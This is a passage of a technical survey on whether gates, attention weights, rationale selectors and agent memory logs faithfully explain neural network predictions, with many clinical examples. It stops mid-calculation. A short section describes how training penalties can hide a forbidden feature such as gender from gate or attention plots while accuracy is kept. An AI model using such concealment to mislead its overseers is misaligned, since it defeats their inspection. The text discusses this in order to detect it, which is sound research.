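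In Gated DeltaNet, a change in the value can likewise offset a change in the gate at any single step. If the memory returns 4 and nothing fades, a gate of 0.9 with a new value of 10 gives 9.4, and so does a gate of 0.45 with a value of 16. Doing this consistently would be harder for a trained model, because the value needed to offset the gate depends on what the memory already holds.

Networks trained differently can also have very different gate values. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) compares an ordinary LSTM with one whose training pushes the gates towards 0 or 1. Both work reasonably well. In the ordinary LSTM, the average input gate value is sometimes below 0.5 even for a meaningful word such as "wrong", while in the other it is fairly high for every word. Someone inspecting these values would draw different conclusions about what each network ignored.

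No one appears to have published the full adversarial test for write gates. For the DMNC, it could work as follows:

1. **Check that the gates matter.** Fix every write gate at its average value and retrain the network. If the recommendations are just as accurate, the differences between gate values are unlikely to explain much. This is a real possibility, since the dual LSTM did nearly as well with no external memory.
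2. **Search for other gates.** For one patient, keep the trained parameters, force the gates to new values and rerun the network from the first code. Make the gates rank the diagnoses as differently as possible without changing any drug's probability by more than 0.01.
3. **Measure normal variation.** Use the differences in gate rankings between networks with different random starting weights as a baseline for steps 2 and 4.
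4. **Train an adversary.** Train a network to give the original's recommendations with differently ranked gates.
5. **Test the gates as guides.** Give each set of gates to a simple model that processes every diagnosis separately, and compare its accuracy.

Jain and Wallace could change attention weights without recomputing the word vectors, but changing a memory write affects what the controller later reads and writes, so the network has to run again. The Jensen-Shannon divergence used in the attention experiments doesn't suit gates, because gate values don't sum to 1. Kendall's τ is a better choice because a uniform change, such as halving every gate, doesn't affect it.

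The search would also be more constrained than it was with film reviews. For the patient in Le and colleagues' case study, it could vary only the ten diagnosis gates and would have to preserve 300 probabilities, whereas for an average review it could vary 179 weights and had to preserve one probability. If very different gates still passed, the diagnoses would most likely be influencing the recommendations by a route outside the memory.

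In the closest published experiment, Chan, Ma and colleagues (2018) changed the inputs instead. Their paper, *Metamorphic Relation Based Adversarial Attacks on Differentiable Neural Computer*, describes adding irrelevant sentences to the stories a DNC answers questions about. In the most extreme case, the DNC's error rate rose from 0 to 98.5%. They compared its gates and other control signals with and without the extra sentences, and concluded that the attacks disrupt writing, erasing and reading. This links changes in the gates to wrong answers, whereas the adversarial test would look for changes in the gates that do not affect the answers.

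### Mixed inputs and innocent-looking gates

Attention weights seem to be unreliable explanations largely because the encoder mixes information between words. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that combines only neighbouring words, decisions flipped after far fewer attention weights were removed. With no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports that in all its models, attention agreed better with the importance of the encoder's vectors than with the importance of the input words at the same positions.

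Write gates have the same problem as attention weights, because what a controller writes at one input can depend on earlier inputs. A high write gate at the third diagnosis may therefore reflect the first. It cannot reflect the tenth if the controller reads in one direction, so the problem is slightly smaller than for attention over a bidirectional LSTM, where the weight on a word may also reflect later words. The simplified LSTM that Levy and colleagues built is the closest equivalent to attention without an encoder, although earlier inputs still affect its gates.

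Hiding a forbidden feature from a gate plot would probably be easy. A developer could add a penalty such as −λ log(1 − g) for the gate value g at every forbidden input. A DNC can use both workarounds that Pruthi and colleagues found. Its controller can carry the information forward and write it at the next step, or it can increase the write vector's magnitude. The DMNC could also use its controllers' final states.

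The deception might be even harder to notice with gates than with attention, because gates can fall at the forbidden inputs without rising anywhere else. Lowering the attention on one word necessarily raises it on others, which can produce an odd-looking plot.

Inspecting every head separately would not solve the problem. Pruthi and colleagues also penalised the highest attention to the gender words in any of BERT's heads. It fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, and accuracy was still 97.1%. A better check is to delete the gender words and compare the predictions with and without them. Setting the gates at those words to zero would miss any information the controller had passed on.

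### Easier to block, but fixed before the question

Write gates are easier to intervene on than attention weights. Setting a gate to zero keeps that step's write out of the memory for every later query, whereas a researcher who wants to block a token with attention has to set its weight to zero for each later query.

A researcher can also zero one gate without rescaling the others. If three attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the first and rescaling the others to sum to 1 raises them to 0.67 and 0.33. Each remaining item then counts more than three times as much, so the test no longer measures only the effect of removing the first.

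However, write gates reveal less about individual answers when the question comes last. In the theory-of-mind experiments, the memory network could attend differently for each question about a story. A DNC would have written the story to memory before seeing the question, so its write gates could not have shown why it answered one question correctly and failed another.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method would have the same limitation if applied to gates. Fitting a weighted sum of the 768 write gates in Qwen3.5-9B to the effects of deletions could show which tokens usually matter, but each token would get the same score for every later response. Replacing each gate value with the write's contribution to a particular output would fix this.

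## Designing gates and memories that can serve as explanations

Most of the networks discussed so far were not built to be explained. One response to their failures is to design a network in which a closed gate blocks its input's content from reaching the predictor, as readers assume it does. This works if every gate is exactly 0 or 1 and everything the predictor receives has passed through a gate. A closed gate then multiplies its input by 0, which removes the input's content. If the gate on gastrointestinal bleeding is closed, replacing that diagnosis with any other would not change what the predictor receives, as long as all the gates kept their values.

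As in Fan's GRU, a nearly closed gate isn't enough, because later steps can amplify what gets through. The proviso that the gates keep their values also matters, because the component that computes them usually receives the whole record, so a gate's value can depend on the diagnosis it blocks.

### Pushing gates towards 0 and 1

A sigmoid gate never reaches 0 or 1, and many gates don't come close. In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues recorded the input and forget gate values of an LSTM translator on 10,000 German-English sentence pairs. The values were spread widely, and most were well away from both 0 and 1.

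Their remedy is to add noise to these gates during training:

```
gate = sigmoid( (score + log U - log(1 - U)) / τ )
```

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time, and τ is a constant set to 0.9. With a raw score of 0.5, the gate is 0.13 if U is 0.1 and 0.95 if U is 0.9. With a raw score of 6, it is 0.99 or higher for both values of U. Training therefore produces a large positive score when a gate has to stay open and a very negative score when it has to stay closed. Making the sigmoid steeper doesn't guarantee gate values near 0 or 1, because training can offset the steeper slope with smaller weights.

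| | Ordinary LSTM | Steeper sigmoid | Noisy gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, perplexity (lower is better) | 57.3 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| German to English, BLEU (higher is better) | 31.00 | 29.73 | 31.95 |
| English to German, BLEU | 21.89 | 21.64 | 22.43 |

The near-binary gates slightly improved performance on all three tasks. They also depended less on exact parameter values. Coarsely rounding and clipping the gates' parameters cut the German-English score from 31.00 to 21.97 in the ordinary LSTM, but only from 31.95 to 31.44 in the LSTM with near-binary gates. Li and colleagues left the output gates unchanged because performance fell when they pushed those towards 0 and 1 as well.

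The new gates are less impressive as explanations. The input gates are fairly high for every word, so plotting them doesn't single out any word. The forget gates are more informative, since the words with low values were mostly punctuation, conjunctions and other words at clause boundaries, where the network discards old content. But the design doesn't meet the condition for a closed gate to remove a word's content. The gate values are close to 0 or 1 but not exactly there, and the output gate reads the current word directly, so a word can change what the LSTM passes on even if every input gate is closed.

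### Letting the classifier see only selected words

Selection models come much closer to meeting the condition because they place the gates on the input itself. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train two networks together. A generator reads the text and marks each word with 1 or 0, and an encoder makes the prediction from the marked words. These words, called the rationale, should be short but sufficient to reach nearly the same prediction as the full text. Nobody tells the generator which words to choose. It learns from this loss:

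```
loss = prediction error + λ_0 x (number of selected words)
                        + λ_1 x (number of switches between selected and unselected)
```

The patterns 0 1 1 0 1 and 0 1 1 1 0 both select three words, but the first switches three times and the second only twice. The last term therefore favours phrases over scattered words. Without the penalties, the generator could select the whole text.

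On/off gates are difficult to train because an on/off choice has no useful slope for gradient descent, and a text of 20 words has more than a million possible selections of words. Lei and colleagues use REINFORCE, which samples selections, measures the loss for each, and makes the better ones more probable. The learning signal is noisy because each sample gives only one loss value for adjusting the gates of all its words.

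Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a gate that can be exactly 0 or 1 and still pass on gradients. For each word, the network predicts two positive numbers, a and b, which determine how likely the gate is to open. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates, for example:

```
k    = (1 - (1 - u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
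t    = -0.1 + 1.2 k
gate = min(1, max(0, t))
```

The second line stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the third clips the result back to between 0 and 1. If a and b are both 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives a gate of exactly 0, a u of 0.5 gives 0.575, and a u of 0.95 gives exactly 1. Over many draws with these values of a and b, the gate is fully closed about 16% of the time and fully open about 21% of the time. When the gate falls in between, it changes smoothly with a and b, so gradient descent can work. An exact formula gives the probability of a fully closed gate, so the designer can choose in advance what share of the text the model should select. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes other models that avoid random sampling by replacing the discrete choice with a deterministic, continuous approximation.

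Bastings and colleagues tested their gates on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. The table shows the percentage of words selected by the gates that came from the right sentences.

| Aspect | Share of text selected | Highest attention weights | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13–14% | 80.6 | 96.3 | 98.1 |
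| Smell | 7% | 88.4 | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7% | 65.3 | 80.2 | 89.8 |

These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the selection with human judgement. On another task, classifying sentences into five levels of sentiment, selecting only part of the text lowered accuracy only slightly. Using about 40% of the text, Bastings and colleagues' model classified 45.8% of sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for a model trained with REINFORCE and 47.4% for one that used all the text.

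The case for faithfulness is that a closed gate multiplies the word's vector by 0 before the classifier reads it, but this design leaves two gaps. First, after training, the model sets each gate to the most probable of closed, open and in between, so some gates can remain fractional. Second, the classifier is a recurrent network that takes a step for every hidden word, with a vector of zeros as input, so it can detect where the selected words were even though it can't identify the hidden words.

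### When the selection carries the answer

Suppose a selector can keep only one word of a film review, and a classifier must predict whether the reviewer liked the film. The two networks train together and develop a code in which the selector keeps the first word for "yes" and the second for "no".

| Review | What the classifier receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The film is a delight | The _ _ _ _ | Yes |
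| The film is a bore | _ film _ _ _ | No |

The selected words don't explain the answers, even though every gate is exactly 0 or 1, every answer is correct, and the classifier never receives "delight" or "bore". The decisive word still affects the answer by influencing which words the selector chooses, so the gates themselves let information bypass the selected words.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training a selector and a predictor together encourages such codes. It proves that if the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are answers to choose from, penalizing each selected feature makes the best solution select at most one. When the answer is uncertain, the pattern of selected features can encode probabilities. An existing method called L2X did something similar in practice, classifying handwritten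 digits with 96.0% accuracy while passing only one of 784 pixels to its predictor.

A selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to pass on only the relevant scan. The predictor can then interpret the scan based on its type, without the troponin value, so the explanation omits troponin. On artificial data with a feature of this kind, three jointly trained methods selected it in only 24 to 62% of examples.

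Their proposed test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with each feature hidden at random with probability one half. Random patterns carry no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible content. It then tries to predict the answer from the selected features. In the film example, "The" and "film" would have appeared equally often in good and bad reviews during training, so the evaluator could only guess.

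Training a new classifier on the selected words would not expose the code, because the new classifier could learn it too. This also limits what one can conclude from FRESH, which *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) compares with the gates of Bastings and colleagues. FRESH extracts the most important words with an existing importance measure and then trains a separate classifier on them. The extractor isn't trained to help that classifier, so it is less likely to learn a code, but the classifier could still be accurate because the choice of words gives away the answer.

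The remedy, REAL-X, uses a network trained with random features hidden as the predictor itself. The selector learns to find the fewest features that let this predictor succeed. The predictor never trains on the selector's patterns, so it can't learn a code. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. INVASE is another existing method, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training.

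| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

With ten digits to choose from, 11.4% is close to guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to L2X, because the evaluator was trained on images with about 392 visible pixels and an image with only one was unlike any of them, but one pixel can't identify a digit. In another test, two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions would be enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best was BASE-X at 2.29.

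REAL-X doesn't prevent one-sided selection, because its selector still processes the whole input before choosing what to keep. For the review "The acting is superb, but the plot is dreadful", a selector that has already computed the answer "no" could keep only "dreadful", and EVAL-X would confirm that this word is evidence for "no". The explanation would then omit both the praise and the step in which the selector weighed it against the criticism.

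The same problems would arise in a DNC with binary write gates and an output that depends only on memory. The controller reads every input before the network answers, so when and where it writes could encode the answer. Designers of a drug-recommendation network could apply the same remedy by training the decoder on memories with randomly opened and closed write gates before training the gates. They would also have to compute each write vector from the current diagnosis alone. Otherwise, content from a diagnosis with a closed gate could enter memory at the next step. Levy and colleagues' experiments with simplified LSTMs suggest that this restriction may reduce accuracy only slightly.

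### A language model built to be interpretable

Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues presented in August 2026, is the most ambitious of these designs. It has no write gates, but its builders started from conditions for explanations that would also apply to write gates. An explanation should be faithful in the sense defined earlier and refer to quantities that help produce the output. If the quantities have names, the names should be accurate, and the explanation should state how much of the prediction the named quantities account for.

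Steerling-8B processes text with a Transformer and then passes the result through a layer of concepts, such as topics or writing styles. The score of each possible word is a sum:

```
score = contribution of concept 1 + ... + contribution of concept n + residual
```

Suppose a word's score is 4.0, with 2.5 coming from a concept for medicine, 1.0 from one for dosage, and 0.5 from the residual. Removing the medicine concept at this layer lowers the score by exactly 2.5. To train the layer, Madsen and colleagues assembled a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model can also measure the effect of masking an input token and retrieve training texts whose representations are similar to its output's. The researchers don't claim that those texts caused the output.

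Madsen and colleagues trained a model with a concept layer on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, the concept layer's overhead stayed small and fixed as models grew, while the models became better at predicting concepts and relied on them more. The concept layer makes up 4% of this model's parameters, and they calculate that it would make up less than 1% in the largest current models.

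The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to words. The Transformer that computes the concepts is about as hard to understand as any other, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have made the whole model understandable. The residual lets information bypass the named concepts, though the model outputs the residual's size. A concept's name can also be incomplete, as in their example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing the variable would have exactly the predicted effect on the score, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sports. As with the coded selections, a readable item carries information that the reader can't see.

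### Memories kept as readable text

Agents built from language models often store their memories as text outside the model. The write gate is then a decision to store or reject a statement, and the system can log that decision. Anyone can read the statement, which largely solves the problem of working out what a write contains.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, score each incoming statement with a weighted sum of its source's reputation, its source's reliability and its novelty. Novelty is high if nothing similar is already in the store. Statements that reach a threshold enter the active store, and the rest go to an archive. With equal weights, a statement with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.7 and passes a threshold of 0.6. The log of these numbers is a faithful explanation of the decision to store the statement, because only the numbers and the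 threshold determine that decision.

In the main experiment, 10 correct statements were mixed with 40 false or outdated ones from less reputable sources. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions using what it retrieved from the store. Averaged over three runs, it got 13.3% right without the gate and 100% with it. The gate admitted all 10 correct statements and 2 to 4 of the others. This test was easy for the gate because the researchers had assigned source labels that matched the truth. Those labels alone also gave 100%, while reputation alone gave 94% and novelty alone gave 58%.

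A more realistic test used Wikipedia and combined 73 facts with 292 false statements. Accuracy was 85.2% without the gate and 98.1% with it. In a separate comparison, removing the source labels lowered the gated accuracy only from 97.8% to 96.4%.

These results show that the gate improves answers on average, but not which statement produced a particular answer. The model may even have used the same information as a rejected statement, either because the memory already held a near-duplicate or because the model knew the fact from its training. The log doesn't cover knowledge from training, which can affect answers without passing through the gate. Zahn and Chana's data suggest how much this knowledge matters. With eight false statements for every true one and no gate, the model got 72.6% right on Wikipedia facts, but only 32.0% on invented measurements of how strongly drugs bind to their targets.

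The log also ends before the question arrives, so it doesn't record how the agent answers. The agent retrieves a batch of statements, and the language model combines them in a computation that is no easier to interpret than before. A list of the retrieved statements narrows down which ones could have influenced the answer, but the model may have ignored most of them.

Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, measured storage and use separately. Their system, STAM, splits patient records into single statements and keeps the current ones in a store called ACTIVE. When a new entry makes a statement outdated, such as one giving an earlier insulin dose, STAM moves the old statement to a store called HISTORY, with a reason and a link to the newer one. A language model makes these decisions. Unlike the score in Zahn and Chana's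 system, the recorded reason is text the model generated, so it may not reflect what determined the decision.

The researchers assessed storage by checking where the evidence for known questions ended up. On questions about hospital records from MIMIC-IV, STAM moved 23.6% of all statements to HISTORY, including 253 pieces of evidence. A version that ignored the medical relations between statements moved 63.3%, including 531 pieces of evidence, and its answers were somewhat worse.

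To test whether answers depended on the HISTORY statements, they answered each question twice, once with statements from both stores and once with the HISTORY statements replaced by more from ACTIVE. The replacement keeps the prompt about the same length, so if an answer becomes wrong, that isn't simply due to a shorter prompt. The table shows how often exactly one of the two answers was correct, for a system of small Qwen3 models and for one that used GPT-5 throughout.

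| Questions about | Small models: right only with HISTORY (%) | Small models: right only without it (%) | GPT-5: right only with HISTORY (%) | GPT-5: right only without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 4.2 | 3.0 | 33.5 | 2.5 |
| Simulated long-term patients | 4.8 | 2.8 | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| Simulated doctor-patient dialogues | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Clinical notes | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

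With GPT-5, a third of the answers about hospital records depended on HISTORY. The share was 60% for questions about a lowest value, though there were only 15 of these, and 0% for the 43 questions that asked for the top items of a list. With the small models, only about 17 of the 400 answers depended on HISTORY, even though it contained hundreds of pieces of evidence. Part of this gap may be because one question can have several pieces of evidence, and because the small models got about 40% of the questions wrong with or without HISTORY. Haghifam and colleagues also point out that including HISTORY can change an answer even when the question's evidence is in ACTIVE.

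Some of these changes may be due to chance. On clinical notes, removing HISTORY made the small models lose as many correct answers as they gained. The test also replaces all the historical statements at once, so it can't identify which one mattered.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, tested individual writes in agents that search for information and rewrite a short text memory after every step. The researchers give each write a credit score, based mainly on how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the new memory replaces the previous one. In 250 runs, they undid single writes by restoring the previous memory and measured the effect on the agent's answers. Undoing the write with the highest credit lowered F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random write and 0.003 for the write with the lowest credit.

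The ranking is therefore informative on average, but the correlation between a write's credit and its measured effect was only 0.16. This is too weak to explain a single answer, even though the score was designed to measure each write's usefulness and every write was in plain language. The score also requires the correct answer, which is available in training but not when an agent answers a new question. To explain such an answer, one could measure how each write changes the probability of the answer the agent gave, then undo the most important writes to check their effect.

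## Gate and attention explanations in medicine and other high-stakes decisions

Doctors and patients have to act on a model's predictions, so designers of clinical models have often offered attention weights or gates as explanations. The DMNC's patient plots are one example. Most of these designers judged their explanations by comparing them with medical knowledge, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

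### Attention over visits and test results

*RETAIN* (2016) introduced a model that predicts illnesses such as heart failure from a patient's past visits. Two recurrent networks run through the visits in reverse order. One gives each visit a single attention weight α, and these weights sum to 1. The other gives each visit a vector β, whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and scale the separate positions of v, the vector that represents the visit's codes. The prediction comes from a weighted sum over the visits:

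```
context = α_1 (β_1 * v_1) + ... + α_t (β_t * v_t)
score   = w · context + b
```

If α and β stay fixed, the score splits exactly into one contribution for each code. The most important input is then the one that changes the prediction most, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*. These contributions are more informative than attention weights or write gates alone, because they include the size of each code's vector and whether the code raises or lowers the risk.

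But α and β change when the record changes. Suppose a patient has two visits with one code each. The first visit has an attention weight of 0.7, and its code would add 2 to the score at full weight. The second has a weight of 0.3, and its code would add 3. The score is 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, so the first code seems to matter more. If deleting that code raises the attention on the second visit to 0.8, the score becomes 2.4. Removing the code with the larger contribution therefore raises the risk slightly instead of lowering it. *RETAIN* does not compare its contributions with the effects of deleting codes.

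*RASPER* (2026), which presents a method for summarising clinical notes, still uses this design to turn the coded part of a patient's record into a vector. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) builds on RETAIN by treating the attention scores as random variables. The spread of a score can show how uncertain the network is about it, but a score with little spread may still have little effect on the prediction.

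Chen and colleagues' own, simpler model predicts whether a heart-failure patient will return to hospital within a year, using 105 features such as blood pressure and medication. The network gives each feature an attention weight and multiplies the feature's value by it. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, had the highest weight in almost all of 50 randomly chosen patients. Chen and colleagues checked the top features against clinical guidelines and found that they made sense, but did not test whether removing features changed the predictions.

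Logistic regression was nearly as accurate on the same 736 patients, with an AUC of 68.4 compared with 69.1 for the attention model, but the two models' top ten features had only three in common. Part of this difference comes from the ranking methods, because the researchers counted how often each feature ranked highly for the attention model but used the size of the coefficients for logistic regression. Even so, several different lists can look medically reasonable.

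Chen and colleagues also suggest that the weights could help clinicians customise treatment. One patient's top features included a calcium channel blocker, which the guidelines advise against for some heart-failure patients. Even a faithful weight would show only that the network used the prescription to predict readmission, not that stopping the drug would keep the patient out of hospital.

Al Olaimat and Bozdag (2024), in *TA-RNN*, also treat attention weights as a measure of influence. Their model predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will have Alzheimer's disease by a later visit. In a version that used six visits, most of the attention went to the last two. The features with the highest average weights were four assessments of memory, thinking and everyday functioning. The researchers note that this is consistent with earlier studies, but they report no test of faithfulness.

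The TA-RNN ablation study gives a reason to doubt the network's attention explanations. It compared the network with a version trained without attention, using F2, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed cases more than false alarms. The scores differed by at most 0.004 in all four settings, and the version without attention scored higher in two. Wiegreffe and Pinter would have dropped such a task from their experiments, since a network that doesn't need attention may not depend on where it attends. Demographic data also enter TA-RNN after the attention step, so the attention weights can't show when those data decided the prediction.

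### Gates over the course of an illness

Pham, Tran and colleagues (2017) plotted gates instead of attention weights for DeepCare, an LSTM that reads one hospital admission per step and predicts, among other things, unplanned readmissions. One plot shows the model's forget gates for a single patient over 2,000 days of illness. They didn't interpret individual peaks or test the gates as explanations.

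Anyone who did interpret such a plot would need to know which patterns the designers built in. DeepCare halves the input gate for planned admissions, on the grounds that emergencies carry more risk. A planned admission therefore can't have an input gate above 0.5, whatever the diagnosis. In one version, the designers also multiply the forget gate by a fixed function of the time since the last admission:

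```
decay = 1 / ln(e + days)
```

This equals 0.29 after 30 days and 0.17 after a year. A low forget gate value may mean only that the patient stayed out of hospital for a month.

A more flexible version learns how time affects forgetting. It raised the F-score for predicting readmission from 77.1% to 79.0% for diabetic patients and from 74.5% to 74.7% for mental-health patients. How the forget gate handles time therefore matters for accuracy, at least in diabetes. But the F-score is computed over many patients, so it doesn't show why the model predicted readmission for one of them.

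In DeepCare, information can also reach the prediction without passing through later forget gates. The final prediction uses weighted averages of the LSTM's states after each admission, taken over the past 12 months, the past 24 months and the whole history. In these averages, an emergency admission from two years ago has about 24% of the weight of one today. The admission keeps that weight even if later forget gates have erased it from the LSTM's memory.

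Besides read gates, Chakraborty and colleagues plotted which hour of an intensive-care patient's stay each memory slot held. They described this as complete traceability of the inputs. But as in the DNC, the controller carries earlier inputs forward, so a slot labelled "hour 12" can contain information from earlier hours. They did not test what the slots contained.

In the master's thesis *CNNs, LSTMs, and Attention Networks for Pathology Detection in Medical Data*, Vogt (2018) tried to interpret gates under nearly ideal conditions. One network classified heart rhythms with an LSTM of only two units, so each type of gate had two values per step. The LSTM's final state was easy to interpret, with both units low for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and high for a normal rhythm.

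Vogt found the gates much harder to interpret. In the plotted example, the candidate content dropped when a noisy stretch of the recording began, which made sense, but the forget and output gates stayed high throughout. Vogt concluded from looking at examples, without measuring faithfulness, that even this simple LSTM "remained a black box". Inspecting the gates may also have explained little about the predictions, because fifteen convolutional layers detected patterns in the signal before it reached the LSTM. Replacing the two-unit LSTM with the maximum of each feature gave an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the LSTM.

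### A display from a different model

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, used data from 216,221 hospital stays at two medical centres, far more than the other studies used. Their system predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of 0.95 at one centre and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a conventional warning score.

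One example is a woman with metastatic breast cancer. A day after admission, the system estimated her risk of death at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from the conventional score. She died ten days after admission. The display highlights a few of the 175,639 data points in her record, including notes about fluid and infection around her lungs, antibiotics, and a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of pressure ulcers.

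Rajkomar and colleagues achieved the reported accuracy with a system that combined three kinds of model. The highlighted items look relevant, but they come from separate attention models, each trained on one type of data, such as notes or medications, so that the same fact would not appear in several places in the display. The attention model for notes had to find its evidence in the notes, even if the combined system relied on something else.

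The main text reports no test of whether deleting the highlighted items would change the 19.9% prediction. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest that a clinician could use such a display to judge whether a prediction rests on credible facts. They call it a proof of concept and say that further research is needed on whether it works for all predictions and is useful in the clinic.

### Checking explanations by restoring missing tests

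*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, October 2026) shows how a clinical explanation can be tested. Kamalov predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, and explained the predictions with Shapley values, which measure the average effect of adding one type of data to every combination of the others. Language models then turned these values into short reports for doctors. The study doesn't cover gates or attention weights, but its design would work for them.

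All 307 patients had complete data. Kamalov hid every combination of four expensive types of data: brain MRI, PET scans for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. The model used the remaining data to make a prediction and explain it. Kamalov then restored the hidden data and measured how the prediction changed.

Kamalov first measured how much of the credit in the explanations went to tests that the model had never received. This "phantom attribution" made up 12 to 23% of all credit, depending on how the model handled missing data, and 28 to 45% when all four tests were missing. The result also depends on the explanation's baseline. When the model filled each gap with the average value and the explanation used the same average as its baseline, phantom attribution was zero by construction. With a different baseline, it was 18% for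 the same model.

Phantom attribution may describe a model's computation correctly, because the model can respond to the value filled in for a missing test or to the fact that the test is missing. It would still mislead a doctor who took it to mean that the patient's scan had mattered. Kamalov acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish invented values from informative gaps.

The reports allow a clearer check, because some state whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov could verify each statement by restoring the test and seeing whether the predicted probability moved by at least 10 percentage points. The open models in the table are three versions of Qwen2.5.

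| Instructions to the language model | Open models: missing tests acknowledged (%) | Open models: statements about obtaining a test that were correct (%) | Claude Sonnet 5.5: acknowledged (%) | Claude Sonnet 5.5: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 47.9 | 38.7 | 90.0 | 16.8 |
| Free text, with the missing tests named | 88.1 | 26.8 | 88.2 | 6.3 |
| Fixed template | 84.8 | 40.5 | 94.5 | 81.5 |
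| Template, with statements checked against the prediction model | 83.6 | 69.4 | 95.2 | 99.9 |

Naming the missing tests made the open models much more likely to mention them, but it didn't make statements about the tests' value more accurate. The language models had no information about what the prediction model would do with a new test result. The open models usually guessed that a test would change the prediction, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually guessed that it would not. Checking the statements solved most of the problem because the check reran the prediction model with the restored data. A gate plot also doesn't show what the model would do with a new result, since it records only one run.

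The study also shows that automatic checks need to be verified. In 50 reports, an automatic checker found no errors about whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. A language model drafted an annotation that marked such errors, or false statements about the patient, in 27 of those reports. A physician accepted the whole annotation without changes, which is weaker evidence than two independent reviews. Kamalov also points out that restoring a test shows how the model responds, but not whether its response is medically right.

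### What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A faithful explanation helps only if people make better decisions with it, and testing that requires experiments with people. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions shown to clinicians came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also received heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

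| | Change in diagnostic accuracy, without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They highlighted regions irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a chance to notice the bias. Clinicians would not have had that chance if an unfaithful explanation had highlighted the lungs instead.

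Other trials have found little or no added benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of important regions raised it to 88.5%, but this gain was not significant. The review also reports that 97 surveyed clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, though such ratings don't establish that explanations improve decisions.

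Some studies do find a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes one in which explanations helped clinicians screen for strep throat. But the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy, even if it didn't help them recognise bad advice.

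A better experiment would change the explanation and keep the advice the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes this design for ten cases. The researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses, and experts checked that the shuffled reasons were medically implausible. Clinicians then chose doses after seeing the AI's recommendation and these reasons, without knowing that the reasons were faulty. A version for gate plots should also test plausible plots from other patients, because clinicians are more likely to notice absurd reasons than plausible ones that belong to someone else.

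### How a plausible plot can raise trust in a wrong prediction

Suppose a network recommends the right drug in 80% of cases, and a doctor is deciding whether to follow it. The gate plot puts the heart attack at the top, which looks sensible. If sensible plots accompany 90% of right recommendations and 90% of wrong ones, the plot carries no information and the doctor's confidence should stay at 80%. A doctor who assumes that only 30% of wrong recommendations come with a sensible plot would instead calculate:

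```
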